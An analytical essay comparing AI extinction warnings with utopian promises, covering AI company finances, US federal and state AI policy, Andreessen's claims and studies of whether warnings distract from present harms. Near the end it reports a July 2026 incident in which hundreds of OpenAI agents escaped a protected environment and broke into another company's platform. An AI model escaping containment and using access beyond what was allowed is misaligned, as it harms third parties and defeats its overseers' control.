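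The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By that measure, customers paying for what the models can do now covered about half of the company's spending, and investors covered the rest because of what they expect later.

Anthropic had told investors that it hoped AI would bring cures and had warned them of existential risk, and neither put buyers off. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, for about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). The price doesn't show how many buyers believed in the cures, because someone who expected only that businesses would keep paying for AI software might have bought the same shares.

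Two weeks before the sale, on 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). Disappointment with AI may explain only part of the fall. Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, found investors worried about returns on AI spending, but also about financing and about the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which might slow the building of data centres. A share price can also fall because profits look likely to arrive in ten years instead of five. Such a delay would be bad news for lenders, but it would not refute Amodei, whose timeline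 starts only when powerful AI exists.

### From promise to law

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He promised more modest benefits than Amodei's. Fox Business' *Vance tells world leaders AI must be 'free from ideological bias'* quotes him as expecting more productive workers, higher wages and safer communities, with AI mostly supplementing jobs rather than replacing them. He introduced this with "We believe", and compared AI to the steam engine.

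The comparison shows that a technology can be very important, but it offers little evidence about which rules would hold AI back. Vance criticized "excessive regulation" in his speech, which the Los Angeles Times described as a rebuke to Europe (*JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation.

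Trump had already signed an executive order on 23 January 2025 that required officials to review, and where necessary undo, measures taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. He justified the order as a way to maintain American leadership in AI and cited the country's past success as evidence. TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans* quotes him crediting that success to free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit".

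The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which followed in July, was more expansive. It promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", and said the opportunity was America's "to seize, or to lose". Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists higher living standards for workers among the plan's aims. The plan's opening passage presents these benefits as AI's potential and does not estimate how likely they are.

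Lowenstein Sandler's *Considerations from America's AI Action Plan* lists earlier executive orders, burdensome agency rules and state regulation among the rules the AI Action Plan was meant to remove. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* notes that the plan was another attempt to stop states from making their own AI rules. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on such rules from a budget bill. The plan's goals are nonbinding, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, but it directed agencies to remove regulations that slow innovation.

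A promise this broad can attract supporters who want different things. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the head of the oil company Chevron looked forward to the next great technological revolution, while a trade group for soft-drink makers praised what the plan would do for manufacturing jobs. Both could support the plan without saying which regulation stood in the way of these benefits.

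On 11 December 2025 Trump went further against the states with an executive order, citing American dominance in AI and the burden of fifty different sets of rules. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the dispute moved back to Congress.

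In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws. It would also have let the government block a dangerous model, but only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Because the proposal to override state laws was part of a federal safety bill, its supporters did not have to rely on a promise of abundance.

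Europeans used promises in a similar way long before the present boom. Joly quotes the Aho Report, which advisers wrote for the European Commission in 2006. The report appealed to fear as well as hope, warning Europeans that "their way of life is under threat" and promising prosperity through research and innovation if leaders acted on a large scale before it was too late. It called for changes to regulation, standards, public purchasing and intellectual property, along with a culture that "celebrates innovation". Joly thinks such reports assume that the public should leave the promoters largely alone and enjoy the results later.

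### What the warnings have moved

Warnings about advanced AI have affected law too, mostly in states that the federal government has been trying to restrain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027 New York will also require frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

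These laws require much less than the people who warn of extinction usually want. None requires a company to stop or slow down. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A legislator could vote for that out of concern about cyberattacks or biological weapons, without considering human extinction.

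The warnings have moved far less money than the promises, partly for commercial reasons. A company can sell access to a model while it works towards a promised cure, but nobody has found a way to charge customers for averting a catastrophe.

### Reasons that need no utopia

Some arguments for light regulation don't depend on promises of abundance. The one American officials use most is competition. Andrews describes the July plan as part of a shift towards American dominance in the face of fierce competition from China. Chinese developers already release capable models, so this argument doesn't rely on an imagined rival.

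The consequences of coming second depend on what AI becomes. Falling a year behind means lost sales if AI is a useful industry like many others, but it could matter enormously if AI gives the leader a decisive military or economic advantage. That second case depends again on the capability premise. Joly noticed the same pattern in European debates about earlier technologies, where people said that latecomers would have no place at all.

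The burden of conflicting state laws is a more ordinary worry. Companies will soon have to report an incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. They can satisfy both laws by reporting to each state within 72 hours, so for now the laws duplicate work more than they contradict each other. The burden would grow if dozens of states adopted their own definitions, forms and audits, and it would be harder on smaller companies unless the laws exempted them, as New York's does. Congress could remove most of it by passing one national law with New York's deadline and Illinois's audits. The complaint about fifty sets of rules is therefore a good argument for a single national law, but it doesn't settle how strict that law should be.

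## Which of these objections also apply to the promises?

Governments and investors have acted on promises about AI without much idea of how likely those promises are, so the six objections to governing by mere possibility may apply to promises too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a good test case because he demanded a testable hypothesis from people who warn of extinction and has made some of the largest promises himself.

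### 1. From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes a habit he noticed in debates about nanotechnology. A speaker begins with a technology that might exist someday and, by the end of the sentence, treats its consequences as urgent, though nobody has argued that the technology is likely. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional", and he accuses both enthusiasts and opponents of it. People say that if machines could read thoughts, we must protect mental privacy, or that if engineers could build things molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, we must prepare for global abundance. His objection applies to both the threat of mind-reading and the promise of abundance, because in each case people skip the question of whether the technology is likely. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, calling for early ethical debate about such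 a future can make it look inevitable before anyone has rigorously tested how likely it is.

One of Nordmann's examples is about ageing. It is fair to say that if people ever learned to stop it, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Foreshortened, this becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts the research will succeed in time is complicit in murder. Nordmann did not attribute the accusation to anyone in particular, but sixteen years later Andreessen made a very similar one in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that AI "can save lives – if we let it", and a few lines later that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He moves from "can" to "will" without estimating how many lives are at stake or how soon AI could save them. *Civilization depends on more AI,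 Marc Andreessen says* (Axios, 2023) restored some of the doubt by summarising his premise as what AI "might" do.

This objection applies fully to the promises, and often more strongly than to the warnings. Hinton and the AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave percentages for extinction, however shaky, while Andreessen gives none for the benefits he promises.

Nordmann wants ethicists to stay close to the present, because he thinks ethical attention is too scarce to waste on incredible futures. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She called speculation a red herring and argued that people should concentrate on achieving what is most valuable, and that an outcome can be bad enough to be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. Nordmann and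 Rip repeated the warning against speculative ethics in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), and Nordmann went on to question whether governing technology well requires knowledge of its future in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*.

One of the claims Nordmann criticized now supports Roache's position. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictured the world in 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was asking people to think through the consequences of "something that remains incredible". AI has advanced so far since then that an ethicist who took Nordmann's advice would have started working on it late.

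But Bostrom was only asking people to consider a possibility, whereas Andreessen uses one to condemn any delay. Nordmann uses global warming as a contrast. The public and politicians, he says, took care to establish that the warming trend was real or at least highly plausible before asking what to do. Someone who promises that AI will cure cancer can likewise support the "if" by explaining which present obstacle AI would remove. Amodei does some of this when he discusses how slowly experiments run. In his manifesto, Andreessen says only that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

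### 2. Andreessen's own test

In June 2023 Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023). The essay calls the extinction warnings non-scientific. "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" Andreessen asks, and he complains that the usual answer is that nobody can prove it won't happen. These are good questions, and he should accept them about his own claims too, since he says in his manifesto that he believes in "testing ideas empirically".

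Some of his promises can be tested. He writes that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient" and "infinitely knowledgeable". Apart from the word "infinitely", this is testable. A school could give the tutor to half its classes and compare results after a year, and researchers could count how many children have one.

His claim about war is much harder to test. He expects AI to reduce wartime death rates dramatically, because leaders with better advice will make fewer terrible decisions. Wars differ so much that it would be hard to tell how many people would have died without AI. In his notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs also objects that nations at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that advanced AI could help them do it.

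Andreessen protects his optimism about employment from being proved wrong by treating both new jobs and the loss of every job as confirming it. He writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which a lasting collapse in employment would refute. But he also imagines machines replacing all existing human labour and writes, "We should be so lucky," because he thinks this would send productivity soaring and lead towards a material utopia.

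The claim that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths is hard to refute. One harmless delay would be enough, but nobody can observe the patients whom an AI that was never built would have cured. The claim also leaves out the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end", which Fortune (2023) asked about.

Andreessen often adds a condition such as "if we let it", which gives him a way to explain any disappointment. In the manifesto, for example, he recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. The United States had about a hundred by then. Andreessen concludes that "Nixon was right" and that the country failed to build the plants, which he blames on the precautionary principle. Utilities had also cancelled many orders because costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected. If AI has cured few diseases by 2040, someone could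 similarly say that regulators never gave it a chance. Sometimes that would be true, so a careful promoter would say in advance how much regulation the forecast assumes.

The best defence of Andreessen is the past record of technology. He points out that people fought starvation with the Green Revolution, darkness with electric light and pandemics with vaccines. By late 2019, after two centuries of fear about machines, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Someone who expects a new technology to be worth having can therefore point to many earlier ones that were, while someone who warns of extinction has no such record to cite. Andreessen has also been right before. In 2011, according to TIME, he wrote that software was "eating the world" when many companies still doubted its importance. He denies being a utopian and says that change happens only "on the margin". He also agrees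 that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

This record supports modest promises much better than large ones. It is a good reason to expect AI to be useful, but no earlier technology cured all diseases, one of the challenges he thinks people will be able to take on. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan made a similar argument when he compared human enhancement to agriculture and plumbing. Nordmann replied that plumbing makes the world more manageable for people with limited bodies but does not remove the limits. Its success is therefore little evidence that anyone can remove them.

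Burton, in *Marc Andreessen's Turkey-Optimist Manifesto*, compares Andreessen to a turkey that judges its future by its past and is then killed. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out learning anything from experience, but it has some force here because Andreessen himself thinks AI is probably more important than electricity and microchips. The more AI differs from earlier inventions, the less we can learn about it from their record.

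The history of technology also includes a delay that saved lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States. This doesn't show that slowing AI would save anyone, but it does show that past technology doesn't support the claim that any slowdown will lead to deaths.

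Jacobs complains that Andreessen changes his account of AI to suit the argument. Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he promises its benefits, but when he replies to the warnings he says it is only code, and no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He could answer that an AI tutor can behave patiently without feeling anything. But then a program could also behave destructively without wanting to, so his argument that AI has no desires would not show that it is safe.

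Promises hold up better under this objection because many of them include dates, so anyone can check whether they came true. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. If "a similar rate" meant adding the same amount each year, the speed in 2020 would be only about 170 bits a minute, or roughly 21 letters. If it meant another twentyfold increase every four years, the devices would have overtaken speech by about 2013. Actual progress fell between the two, and the devices became much faster but missed the projected date. In 2023 researchers reported that a patient with implanted electrodes had reached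 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of conversation.

If an extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to record it, and survival is often weak evidence against one. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, the chance that the first forecaster was right falls only from 50% to about 48% (0.90 / 1.89). Now suppose an optimist gives an 80% chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040 and a sceptic gives 10%. If no cure arrives, the chance that the optimist was right falls from 50% to about 18% (0.20 / 1.10). Part of the difference comes from the size of the percentages, since survival would count heavily against someone who had given extinction by 2050 a 95% chance. Andreessen puts no dates on his promises, so he gives up most of the advantage of being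 testable.

### 3. Lives lost to delay

Andreessen's accusation that delay is murder cuts debate short, much as Bush did when he said America could not wait for the final proof. Someone who believes it is unlikely to accept six months of public consultation. The accusation covers a week's delay as well as a decade's, and a hospital's diagnostic software as well as the largest new models. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. A legislator could restrict the riskiest systems and leave medical research alone unless the cures depended on those systems, as Andreessen would have to argue.

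Promises, however, seldom lead governments to claim emergency powers. Someone who promises a cure usually asks officials for money or permission, or asks them not to interfere. Legislators can restore a rule they have repealed, but they cannot easily recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

Arguments about an international race come closer to the language of emergency. Andreessen ends his essay by calling Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk". He compares the contest to the Cold War and wants the West to drive AI into its economy as fast as possible. Security scholars would recognise this as securitisation. Most of the urgency here comes from fear of a rival, even though he has spent the essay promising abundance.

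In January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency, and three days later he told the World Economic Forum that he would use emergency declarations to speed up the approval of power plants for AI. Such powers are far milder than detention without trial, but they can shorten the reviews in which local people raise objections. The objection about urgency therefore partly applies to the promises, most clearly when their supporters also appeal to a race or a death toll.

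### 4. Who speaks for the future

In his manifesto, Andreessen lists the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" among the enemies of progress. The week he published it, Axios reported that he had the attention of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and would be a star guest at Schumer's next expert forum on AI. People whose main qualification is that they built or funded the technology can gain influence over the law by making promises about it.

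This influence differs from the power Amoore describes at the border, because a patient can usually decline a new drug, while a traveller cannot refuse the search. The objection therefore applies to the promises in part. It is stronger when promoters persuade a national government to override local rules, because people who never bought the product then lose their say over it.

Investors are better able than voters to hold promoters to account, because American securities law forbids companies to mislead people who buy their shares. But the law also protects honest forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages from a listed company over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors must show that the speaker knew the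 statement was false.

Congress left initial public offerings out of this protection, so Anthropic could not rely on it for what it told buyers in November 2026. American courts may still consider specific warnings when they decide whether a company misled anyone. A sentence about existential risk in such a filing therefore also has a legal use, because it would make it harder for a disappointed shareholder to complain that nobody had mentioned the danger.

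Vagueness also helps protect companies legally, because courts often treat broad optimism as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by forecasting next year's revenue than by hoping to cure disease. Andreessen's firm, a16z, says on a page about its AI investments that there can be "no assurance that the investments will be profitable". Remnants of similar fine print for investors are still visible at the bottom of a copy of the manifesto that the artist Grosser partly blacked out, but Andreessen attaches no such caution to his claim about lives.

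People who warn of extinction face no comparable rules unless they are selling shares, and neither do people who make promises to the public or to Congress. A senator who votes for light regulation because she expects AI to end cancer cannot sue anyone if it doesn't.

### 5. Attention for present problems

Nordmann complained that the dream of controlling machines by thought distracted ethicists from deep brain stimulation, which already alters patients' movements and moods through implanted electrodes. Promises about AI could distract people in the same way. Doctors can cure most cases of tuberculosis with existing drugs, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year. A health ministry that expects AI to end all disease might put off building the clinics that would deliver those drugs.

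Promises about AI could divert money from present needs such as health care, but, as with the warnings, nobody has yet found a real case. The huge sums going into data centres don't show that this has happened, because most of those investors would not otherwise have paid for clinics. A cut in a public health budget that officials justified by pointing to AI would be much better evidence.

Andreessen tries to turn attention away from present harms. In his manifesto, he lists "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability" alongside "existential risk" as names for a campaign of "mass demoralization". He also writes that more technology can solve every material problem, including those technology created. A reader who believed this would see little reason to spend time on a biased hiring system today.

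Promises may also crowd out other subjects more easily than warnings do. Amodei (2026) writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions". He regrets this, and he has a stake in how people see both opportunity and risk, but the Trump administration's AI policies fit his description. The objection applies to the promises in part, because we lack evidence that they have displaced any particular subject.

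### 6. Who counts as everyone

This objection applies in full to the promises, and more strongly than to the warnings, because extinction would include everyone, while a cure can reach some people and not others. Andreessen calls the development and spread of AI a moral obligation "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future". Doctors in rich countries began using effective combinations of HIV drugs in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about one in fifty people who needed them in sub-Saharan Africa was receiving them.

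Andreessen replies that companies earn most by selling to the largest possible market, so they lower prices until nearly everyone can afford the product, as happened with radios and mobile phones. In his manifesto, he also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of new technology capture only about 2% of its economic value.

The 2% is an average for past inventions, and it does not show how the rest of society divides the other 98%. If a company replaces its translators with AI, it saves their wages and its customers may pay less, while the translators look for other work. Society as a whole can gain even if the translators never recover what they lost. The HIV drugs eventually became much cheaper, but too late for many people who needed them in the 1990s.

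Andreessen divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from it, and he suspects paid safety researchers of being Bootleggers. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. Lighter regulation would probably help many of them, so by the same standard his opposition to regulation could also be self-interested.

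| Objection | Extinction warnings | Utopian promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility replaces probability | Partly: in full only if the advice ignores the odds | Fully: promoters seldom give any odds |
| 2. Nobody can show the claim false | Partly: people can test some steps, but the outcome happens only once | Partly: dated promises can fail in public, but "if we let it" excuses failure |
| 3. Urgency cuts debate short | Partly: more so when the action is irreversible | Partly: mainly when promoters invoke a race or lives lost to delay |
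| 4. Authority passes to those who claim to see the future | Partly: governments would need power to enforce limits | Partly: promoters gain influence, though investors have some legal protection |
| 5. Present problems lose attention | Partly: critics must show what lost out | Partly: critics must show what lost out |
| 6. "Humanity" hides who gains and who pays | Partly: everyone would die, but prevention has unequal costs | Fully: both benefits and costs can be unequal |

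## Do extinction warnings help to sell the promises?

Some critics think the warnings and the promises both rest on the claim that AI will be immensely powerful. Anyone who says that AI might kill everybody is making that claim, and perhaps also saying that only the people building it can keep it under control. If these critics are right, an executive who warns of extinction also makes promises such as a cure for cancer more believable.

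The idea owes a lot to Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. He uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that borrows the exaggerations it attacks. For example, if a company claims that its software can read people's personalities from their faces, a critic who warns that this will end privacy is repeating the claim that the software works. Vinsel mostly criticized scholars and journalists, and Vice admitted when discussing the word that its own writers often did this. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he later complained that academics who denounce technology's harms often prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, which have not yet harmed anyone.

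The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, applies a similar argument to artificial general intelligence. Its researchers describe the promises and the warnings as "twin myths" that make AI look powerful and worth investing in. They think the warnings attract interest in AI, much as a clumsy attempt at censorship makes people more curious about what is being hidden. They also argue that AI is weaker than either side claims, citing a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey dates from early 2025 and is now weak evidence because AI has advanced so much since then.

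In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan goes further than AI Now. He thinks executives make themselves indispensable by warning of catastrophe, justify unlimited spending by racing to build the technology, and escape democratic oversight by claiming a unique responsibility for it. He calls this "neither accidental nor benign", while AI Now mostly describes the effect of the warnings. A sincere warning could raise a company's value as much as a cynical one, so evidence that the warnings are sincere would weaken O'Sullivan's argument more than AI Now's.

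O'Sullivan's own history makes it unlikely that the warnings began as a sales pitch. He traces the idea of superintelligence to Cold War strategists and mathematicians, and then to a circle around Yudkowsky that formed years before OpenAI existed. On his account, companies adopted an idea that others had already developed.

### Do warnings bring in money?

Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. The philosophers ask whether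 each effect occurs, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not all neutral.

As the warnings spread, funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains both the investment and the alarm. They found no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. They add that some warnings, such as the one that a language model could help somebody make a biological weapon, don't describe an all-powerful machine.

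A warning could still help to sell a promise by convincing people that AI will become very capable. Suppose an investor thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving and an 80% chance of staying under control if it does. The promise requires both, so she can consider it at most 24% likely. If insiders' warnings persuade her to raise the first figure to 50% and lower the second to 60%, that maximum rises to 30%, although she is now much more worried. If the warnings raise the first figure only to 35% and still lower the second to 60%, the maximum falls to 21%. Whether a warning helps to sell the promise therefore depends on which figure it changes by the larger factor.

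Extinction is also an unusual risk for an investor, because it would destroy all her investments. If it happened, she would be no better off for having bought shares in a supermarket instead of an AI company. She has more reason to worry about smaller disasters, which could lead to a ban that ruins the AI company without hurting the supermarket.

This may be why *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) described the prospect of an apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for prices. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued that such stories help companies impress people with their technology. Investors' calm shows that the warnings don't frighten them away, but not that the warnings attract them. A better test would compare what investors paid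 just before and just after a prominent warning. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI while LeCun, its chief AI scientist, was dismissing the risk of extinction, so companies can spend on this scale without the warnings.

### Do warnings let companies shape the rules?

Company leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society who had no AI to sell. Swoboda and colleagues think executives owe their influence to money and power that they already had. Tobacco and energy companies gained influence by downplaying dangers, so an industry that wanted weak rules would be taking an unusual risk by emphasizing its own. A company that wanted to spread alarm would also have little reason to stop its staff from telling officials about safety risks, but whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator in July 2024 that OpenAI's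 employment agreements did this.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They point out that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. California has since passed SB 53, whose duties fall on the largest developers, including the companies whose leaders warn of extinction. President Biden's order on AI, one of O'Sullivan's examples, likewise placed its firmest obligations on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing.

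People who want opposite policies make versions of this argument. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help companies avoid regulation. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wanted fewer rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that suited it. Andreessen and Vance also attacked the warnings, so they probably didn't think the warnings helped speed up development.

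Washington largely let the companies regulate themselves, as O'Sullivan's account would predict, but the warnings were not the main reason. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Trump encouraged companies to police themselves because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of competitors like China. Researchers at the AI Now Institute connect the warnings to this motive too, arguing that people who describe AI as extremely dangerous strengthen the case for keeping it from China, and so for racing China to develop it.

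Companies could also profit from a warning by slowing down together. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over a public agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) describes the claim that the agreement broke competition law. If four rivals slow down together, each can spend less without falling behind the others, while customers wait longer for better products. The agreement could be illegal even if every company that signed it sincerely feared a disaster.

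### Do warnings draw attention from present harms?

O'Sullivan contrasts the debate about superintelligence with the situation of an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by an algorithm. He thinks such people "dissolve into background noise" when the public talks about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

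The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

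In Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
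|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

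These results are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about politics, because participants could give every danger a high score, while legislators have limited time and must choose which to address. Reading five headlines is also different from seeing years of news coverage. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as highly as that of immediate harms, so many may not have pictured everyone dying.

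Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also included headlines about AI's benefits, which could have tested whether promises distract people from present harms. Participants rated AI as more capable of producing benefits than existential harm, and thought the benefits more likely. But the article reports the effects of only the extinction headlines. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, but they don't settle whether promises do.

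Swoboda and colleagues add some evidence from outside the laboratory. Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as the warnings spread, and organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding. Biden's order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias, for example, might spend money on cleaning up training data, which may do little to prevent a loss of control.

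Extinction warnings may not hold public attention well enough to displace many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public involvement in governing AI, found that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. People became more concerned when messages described nearby harms to jobs, relationships or mental health. One reason may be that people avoid thinking about death.

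### Resignations and a lawsuit

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent about three years helping to train models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

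Within days, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. This fits Coxon poorly, because he had just quit that work and wanted a temporary ban on making models more capable. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejects Coxon's forecast but defends him against people who called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, whether or not their beliefs were sound.

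Coxon's testimony also supports part of O'Sullivan's account. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe they must build superintelligence first because nobody else will act responsibly. By his account, they believe they are indispensable and aren't just saying so to raise money.

Editors at the news site TechCrunch disagreed about how to interpret AI companies' warnings, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec thought companies that report their models' misbehaviour might be unintentionally showing off their abilities. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look like polished publicity and suggested that companies lacked full control of their models. In one incident in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and broke into another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice.

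That incident opens Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November. The nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing new models. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers.

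Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. They quote Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. They agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

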